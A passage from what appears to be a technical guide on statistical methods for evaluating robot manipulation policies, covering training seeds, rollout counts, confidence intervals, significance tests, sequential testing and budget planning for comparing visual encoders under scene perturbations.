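The weights given to different factors matter just as much. *HUMANO* (2026) averages seven factors equally, including reworded instructions, sensor noise and the robot's starting pose. As with LIBERO-Plus's total score, a policy can raise its score by understanding instructions better, without becoming more robust to visual changes. *Is Success All You Need?* also weights seven conditions equally, because pooling all attempts would give more weight to conditions with more attempts. Equal weights are a reasonable default,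 but they don't reflect how often each change occurs where the robot is used; in a windowless factory, for example, a robot may never encounter new daylight.

### What a table should always show

For each encoder, factor and strength, a results table should show:

- training-condition success and shifted success side by side, from the same scenes;
- the strict success rate, with any partial-credit score in a separate column;
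- the number of attempts and training seeds, with confidence intervals;
- results for each task, at least in an appendix, and the weights behind every average.

Readers can calculate the drop, the retained share and the worst case from the success rates, but they can't recover the success rates from a drop alone. The team should choose its main score before the test. For deployment, that should usually be the success rate under the changed conditions, weighted by how often each change is likely to occur. To find out which encoder's features tolerate a change better, the team should compare policies whose success rates under the training conditions are similar and well away from 0% and 100%. It should also measure directly how much the features change.

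## How many training seeds and rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose a policy with one encoder succeeds in 45% of rollouts under a new lamp, and a policy with another encoder succeeds in 38%. The gap may come from the encoders, from random variation between rollouts, or from random variation between training runs. Extra rollouts reduce only the error from variation between rollouts.

### Two sources of noise

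Let $S$ be the number of training seeds, $R$ the number of rollouts of each trained policy and $p$ the average success rate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates from seed to seed. The variance of the measured average is then about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{S\,R} .$$

If success rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across training seeds, then testing three seeds with 50 rollouts each gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0064/3 + 0.24/150}$, or about 6 points. Unlimited rollouts of the same three policies would lower it only to 4.6 points. Spreading the original 150 rollouts over ten seeds, 15 for each, would lower it to 4.7 points, so seven more training runs help about as much as unlimited testing.

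A team doesn't know $\sigma$ in advance and has to estimate the spread from the few seeds it has. The standard deviation $s$ of the measured success rates already includes both seed and rollout noise, since $s^2 \approx \sigma^2 + p(1-p)/R$. In the example, $s$ is about 10.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average over $S$ seeds is the measured average plus or minus $t\,s/\sqrt{S}$. The factor $t$ accounts for the uncertainty in $s$ and is 4.3 with three seeds but close to 2 with many.

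| Seeds per encoder | 95% half-width, as a multiple of $s$ | Half-width in the example (points) | Difference between two encoders that a test would usually detect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 26 | 33 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

"Usually" here means with 80% power: if the true difference is that large, a t-test finds it in four out of five such experiments.

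*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast such intervals narrow as seeds are added, using agents trained by reinforcement learning on eight simulated tasks with 20 seeds each. The average half-width fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. The percentages may not carry over to behaviour cloning, since reinforcement learning may vary more from seed to seed because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it learns from. But three policies trained by behaviour cloning can agree by luck just as easily.

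The formula uses the number of separate training runs behind an average, which can be much larger than the number of seeds listed in a paper's methods section. Burns and colleagues used three seeds, but each encoder's average rests on 60 separately trained policies. If the runs vary independently by 8 points, seed noise adds only about 1 point to that average. When a single policy learns all the tasks together, three seeds give only three training runs.

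### Reading a three-seed table

RayViT, the encoder that receives ray maps, was part of such a multi-task policy. Wang and colleagues trained each version with three seeds and ran 50 rollouts on each of 16 tasks. With moved cameras, the policy that received only images scored 24.0 ± 0.5% and the one with ray maps 37.3 ± 1.2%. The difference is 13.3 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 1.2^2}{3}} \approx 0.75 ,$$

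so $t$ is about 18 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 11 to 16 points.

The spread of ±0.5 is suspiciously small. With 800 rollouts per seed, chance in the rollouts alone should produce about ±1.3, so these three seeds probably agreed partly by luck. The conclusion would still hold if both versions varied by 5 points from seed to seed, because the half-width would then be about 11 points, which is less than the measured gain.

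The evidence for the auxiliary loss, which pulls the features of different cameras together, is much weaker. In the version that uses ray maps only in the class token, adding this loss raised success with moved cameras from 30.6 ± 8.7% to 37.0 ± 3.5%. This gain of 6.4 points has a standard error of 5.4, so $t$ is about 1.2, well below the roughly 3.5 needed for significance. The confidence interval runs from −12 to +25 points. With the cameras in their original places, adding the loss raised success by 4.8 points with much less scatter ($t$ of about 3.5, against a threshold of 2.8).

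The $t$ values also depend on which standard deviation the "±" refers to. Wang and colleagues' results list three seeds that score 0%, 0% and 2% on a task as 0.7 ± 0.9 for some methods and 0.7 ± 1.2 for others. The smaller value comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of seeds, and the larger from dividing it by one less, which is the right choice for a sample. If the averages for RayViT and the image-only policy also use the smaller version, the three $t$ values fall from 18, 1.2 and 3.5 to about 14, 1.0 and 2.8, which puts the last one right at the threshold.

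### Seeds that agree until the scene changes

The version without the auxiliary loss scored 38.4 ± 1.7% with the original cameras and 30.6 ± 8.7% with moved ones. Chance in the rollouts accounts for about 1.4 points of spread in either condition. That could explain most of the variation between seeds with the original cameras, but hardly any of it with the moved ones.

The likely cause is underspecification, meaning that many different networks fit the training data equally well, and the data do not determine how any of them behaves elsewhere. With a fixed camera, for example, the policy from one training run may rely more on the mug's position in the image and the policy from another more on the gap between mug and gripper, but the difference won't be visible until the camera moves.

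If the spread between seeds often grows under perturbation, a pilot study in the original scene will underestimate the number of seeds that the perturbed test needs. RayViT's results suggest that this happens often but not always. Of the 11 versions that Wang and colleagues tested with three seeds in both conditions, seven had a larger spread when the cameras moved and four had a smaller one. Three seeds also give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. Even if the true spreads were equal, a fivefold ratio like the one above would appear in about 7% of comparisons.

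Results sometimes vary little between seeds. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added different kinds of memory to the vision-language-action model π0.5 and tested the resulting policies on LIBERO-Plus with changed light, changed backgrounds and sensor noise. The standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.2 to 0.5 points. But the policies all started from the same pretrained weights and succeeded in 83% to 97% of attempts, which left little room for seeds to differ. The tests also did not include moved cameras.

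Two studies of one low-cost arm show how far results can diverge between seeds on a real robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four policy types on picking a green ball from between two red ones and dropping it in a basket, in about half the light of the demonstrations. One was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model whose vision-language part, including the image encoder, stayed frozen. Cowling trained it on the same 200 demonstrations with four seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the random noise in training. With the four resulting policies, the arm left its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts.

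No offline measurement predicted this failure. The companion study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), scored the same four policies on 25 demonstrations that none of them had trained on, and their errors differed by about 1%. Error on demonstrations can't show whether a policy will fail to start moving, because the demonstrator always moved.

These differences show that seeds can differ greatly on a robot, but the dim light is probably not the main cause. In a separate test of five SmolVLA policies, the arm started moving in 32 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 36 of 50 in bright light. The demonstrations began with a few seconds of no movement, and some training runs may have taught the policy to keep still.

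The variation between training runs differed across the four policy types. Two Diffusion Policy seeds trained on the same 100 demonstrations scored 6 of 10 and 0 of 10, and the second scored 0 again when Cowling retested it. For ACT and π0.5, the differences between training runs were no larger than chance would produce, although ten rollouts per test may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The number of seeds a study needs therefore depends on the policy as well as the encoder, and a team can determine it only by training several.

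### Reporting the best checkpoint

Wang and colleagues evaluated each model after 30, 40 and 50 rounds of training and reported the best result. Many papers do something similar, which inflates the score. If the checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation $\tau$, the best score will be too high by an average of about $0.85\,\tau$ with three checkpoints and $1.5\,\tau$ with ten.

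With RayViT's 800 rollouts per model, $\tau$ from rollouts alone is about 1.4 points, and the bias from picking the best checkpoint is at most slightly more than 1 point. At a 40% success rate, the bias is about 6 points with 50 rollouts and about 13 with ten. Training more seeds does not reduce this bias if a team picks the best checkpoint separately for each seed.

Choosing the best of three checkpoints for every encoder is still unfair, because it favors encoders whose results vary more between checkpoints. Suppose one encoder's success rate in the perturbed scene varies by 9 points between checkpoints and another's by 1 point. Choosing the best of three adds nearly 8 points to the first and less than 1 to the second. The problem is worst when the team chooses by success in the perturbed scene, where the variation is often largest.

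The simplest remedy is to test the last checkpoint, as Cowling did. A team that wants to select a checkpoint can use one set of rollouts to choose it and a new set to report its performance. Validation loss requires no rollouts, but Cowling found it a poor guide across 82 checkpoints and 930 real rollouts. Among policies of one type, lower error on unseen demonstrations correlated with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone would predict. The correlation disappeared among seeds trained on the same demonstrations.

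For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the action error stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run of these two policies after a tenth of its schedule. The loss measures how well the network removes noise from a demonstration at every noise level, not how good its final action is.

### The uncertainty in one success rate

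The textbook interval for a success rate $\hat p$ from $n$ rollouts, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down for the small samples and extreme results that perturbed tests produce. After 0 successes in 10 attempts it has zero width, as if ten failures proved that the policy can never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $z = 1.96$ it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

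The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains every success rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of the observed number of successes or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of that number or fewer. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is slightly wider than intervals without that guarantee.

| Successes | Wilson interval (%) | Clopper–Pearson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28 | 0–31 |
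| 4 of 10 | 17–69 | 12–74 |
| 20 of 50 | 28–54 | 26–55 |
| 40 of 100 | 31–50 | 30–50 |

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter lower bound than Clopper–Pearson's. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This brings the coverage to exactly the chosen level, but the same result can give slightly different bounds.

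All these intervals assume independent rollouts under constant conditions. Vincent and colleagues note that continuing until enough rollouts have gone well breaks this assumption, as does testing while the sun sets. They recommend writing down, before testing, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting positions.

Ten rollouts measure a policy's success rate very imprecisely, even under constant conditions. Cowling tested 12 pairs of runs in which the same policy faced the same ten object placements twice. The two scores in a pair differed by 2 successes on average, and 40 of the 120 individual outcomes changed. Human error adds a little more uncertainty. When Cowling checked the operator's notes against the recordings, 27 of 1,340 outcomes had been noted incorrectly.

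### Comparing two policies

In Burns and colleagues' small test on a real robot, a policy with one encoder succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and a policy with another in 0 of 10. Fisher's exact test takes the total of four successes as given and asks how they would fall if the two policies were equally good. The chance that all four would go to the first policy is

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.043 ,$$

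and counting the equally extreme opposite result doubles it to about 0.09.

Barnard's test lets the total number of successes vary. It calculates the chance of a difference at least this extreme for every success rate the two policies might share, and takes the largest. For the same data, this gives a p-value of about 0.04. The result is significant at the usual 5% level by one standard test but not the other, which is a good reason to choose the test in advance. Barnard's is usually more sensitive for small samples. A confidence interval is more informative than either test. The Newcombe method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts the difference between 4 and 69 percentage points.

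Both tests concern these two policies only. Neither can show that the first encoder would win again after another training run.

Two results can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, and *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns against calling them indistinguishable on that basis. For example, with 50 and 66 successes in 100 attempts each, the Wilson intervals overlap between 56% and 60%, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

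Another is to judge the sample size by the interval for a single policy. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task for resolving differences smaller than 10 points, because that many give each success rate an interval of about ±10. But the difference between two such rates has an interval of about ±14. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of rollouts that each policy needs for 80% power is roughly

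$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 rollouts per policy. The other rows use the same slightly more exact calculation.

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 24 |
| 40% and 70% | 42 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
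| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 65% and 70% | about 1,380 |

Real-robot studies typically run 10 to 60 rollouts per policy, enough to detect gaps of 30 points or more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2026 survey, quotes a warning from the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". The survey also notes that the COLOSSEUM benchmark reported each baseline without intervals, using one training seed and one evaluation seed.

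A Bayesian analysis leads to similar sample sizes but expresses the result as a probability. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared a pancake-flipping policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 rollouts with another that succeeded in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still about an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With ten times as many rollouts and the same success rates, that chance would be close to zero.

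### What matched scenes save

Testing both policies on the same scenes can reduce the number of rollouts needed. McNemar's test uses only the scenes that one policy solved and the other failed, and checks whether one policy solved significantly more of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* states that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap, compared with 93 unmatched rollouts per policy in the table above.

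That figure is right if the policies' outcomes differ in about 30% of the scenes, for example if one policy alone succeeds in 25% and the other alone in 5%. If the outcomes are independent despite the matching, they differ in about half the scenes and the test needs 96 pairs, so matching saves nothing. In Cowling's repeated tests, 40 of the 120 placements changed from success to failure or back, close to the 44 expected if outcomes were independent. Matching still prevents one policy from getting easier scenes than the other, but it may not halve the number of rollouts needed.

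### Stopping early without cheating

Checking the p-value after every few rollouts and stopping once it drops below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to get one. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed in numerical experiments that using Barnard's test this way pushes the false positive rate above the intended 5%.

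Their own test, STEP, allows a look after every pair of rollouts:

1. The evaluator chooses the permitted false-positive rate, say 5%, and a maximum number of rollouts per policy.
2. The method divides the 5% evenly over all the looks, as a budget of risk.
3. A computer works out beforehand which combinations of successes justify stopping at each look, so that the total risk stays within the budget whatever success rate the two policies share.
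4. After each pair of rollouts, the evaluator looks up the current score and either stops or continues.

In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues tested a single policy under a visual shift. A two-armed robot had to clean up a spill, first with a familiar white towel and short blue mug, then with a checkered towel and tall cyan mug. Success fell from 80% to 28% over 50 rollouts per condition, but STEP would have detected the drop after 8 to 13, depending on the maximum number of rollouts chosen. Small gaps still require many rollouts. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate with 68% and 76% success, STEP reached no decision after 100 rollouts each.

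A later method from the same group also accepts partial credit. For each pair of rollouts with scores $r_1$ and $r_0$ between 0 and 1, *Beyond Binary Success* updates a running total of evidence:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big), \qquad X_0 = 1 .$$

The weight $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. The evaluator stops when $X$ reaches 20. If the first policy is no better than the second, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 and wrongly favors the first policy is at most 5%.

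The fixed plan for five real-robot tasks had 500 rollouts. STEP would have needed 376 with yes-or-no results, and the newer method would have needed 286 with partial credit. On an apple-cutting task, partial credit separated the policies after 29 rollouts each, while yes-or-no success had not after 50. The two scores measure different things, since a policy can get further through a task without finishing it more often.

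Sequential tests reduce the number of rollouts a comparison needs, but not the number of training runs. They assume each policy is fixed, so their error rates apply to comparing the two trained policies, not the encoders. To compare encoders with the same guarantee, a team would have to train a new policy for every rollout.

### Many encoders and many factors

Comparing every pair of 15 encoders takes 105 tests. If all 15 were equally robust, about five of those tests would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. Testing three perturbation factors separately would triple both numbers.

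The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and *Beyond Binary Success* uses it to compare four policies. For 105 pairs, each test needs a p-value below 0.0005. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one would then take about 850 rollouts per policy instead of 356. Comparing 14 encoders with one reference, such as the encoder a laboratory already uses, requires 14 tests and about 640 rollouts per policy. A team can reduce the number of rollouts further by naming one main comparison in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

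The correction also has to cover unreported tests. If someone tests six factors and reports only the one where the new encoder did better, the correction should count all six tests.

### Tasks, seeds and scenes in one analysis

A study with several tasks, seeds and scenes yields thousands of rollouts, and treating them as independent makes the result look far too certain. A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for how the rollouts are grouped by training run and scene. It randomly draws training runs with replacement, then draws scenes within each run, and recomputes the difference between the encoders. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

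With few seeds, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples, and their spread is on average $\sqrt{2/3}$ of what it should be. The t-interval above widens to account for the small number of seeds. Ten seeds give over 90,000 different resamples and a much smaller bias.

A mixed-effects model describes all the rollouts with one equation:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = \alpha_e + \beta_c + \gamma_{ec} + a_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{run},c} + d_{\text{scene}} .$$

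Here $\alpha_e$ is the effect of the encoder, $\beta_c$ is the effect of the condition (original or perturbed), and $\gamma_{ec}$ measures whether one encoder loses more than another under the perturbation. The last three terms are random effects for tasks, training runs and scenes. The training run needs a separate effect for each condition because policies trained with different seeds may perform similarly in the original scene but differently in the perturbed one.

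Tasks belong among the random effects if the claim is about manipulation in general. The ten tasks in the test are then a sample, which makes the interval wider. If the claim is only about those ten tasks, the differences between them are not a source of error. Whichever model is used, two or three training runs per encoder are too few to estimate the variance between runs reliably.

### Spending a fixed budget

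If one training run costs $c_T$ and one rollout $c_R$, the number of rollouts per policy that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

$$R^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2}} .$$

With a success rate of 40% and a spread of 8 percentage points across seeds, the best number of rollouts per seed is about 60 if a training run uses as much of the budget as 100 rollouts, 19 if it uses as much as ten, and 6 if it uses as much as one. In simulation, training uses most of the budget. On a real robot, each rollout takes minutes of a person's time, while a small policy on frozen features can train unattended. Real-robot tests should therefore often use many seeds with few rollouts each, rather than follow the common practice of testing one policy many times.

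The next table shows 100 rollouts of one encoder in one condition, with the same assumptions.

| Seeds × rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 9.4 |
| 5 × 20 | 6.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 5.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 5.2 |

The first row's single seed also gives no estimate of the seed spread, so the team could not calculate the 9.4.

Suppose a team has 15 candidate encoders and can afford 3,000 simulated rollouts under the perturbation that matters most. Sharing them equally, with four seeds and 50 rollouts per seed, would leave an interval of about ±18 points on the difference between any two encoders. A plan in two stages does better:

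1. Write down the main comparison, the score, the statistical test and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Train three seeds of every encoder and run 30 rollouts of each policy on a shared set of scenes. This uses 1,350 rollouts.
3. Keep the three most promising encoders. The screening is too noisy to rank them, and it may lose a good one.
4. Train ten new seeds of each finalist and run 55 rollouts per policy on new scenes. This uses the other 1,650.
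5. Base the conclusions on the second stage alone, because the finalists got there partly through good luck in the first.
6. If a robot is available, take the two best encoders to it, with ten seeds and about ten rollouts per seed in each condition.

The second stage gives an interval of about ±10 points for one planned comparison, or ±12 after a Bonferroni correction for all three pairs. The plan takes 75 training runs instead of 60. On the robot, 200 rollouts per condition would give an interval of about ±16 points, enough to confirm only a large difference. Every condition also needs rollouts in the original scene, which the 3,000 rollouts do not include.

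### Do large effects need so many seeds?

Researchers with one or two seeds often argue that their effect is too large to be noise, and for some results this is convincing. When Ding and colleagues hid image regions during training, success on a blue tabletop rose from 0.7% to 78% over 150 real attempts per policy. Even with a seed spread of 10 points, which would be larger than most in this section, that gap would be more than five times the difference typically expected from seeds alone.

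The argument depends on knowing that the spread between training runs is about 10 points, which a single run per method can't show. Cowling's two Diffusion Policy seeds, with identical demonstrations and settings, were 60 points apart in their first tests. Training each method once more would check a result like Ding and colleagues' with little extra work. If the second pair also differed by 60 points or more, few readers would ask for ten seeds. Most differences between good encoders are closer to 5 or 10 points, and even ten seeds are barely enough to detect those.
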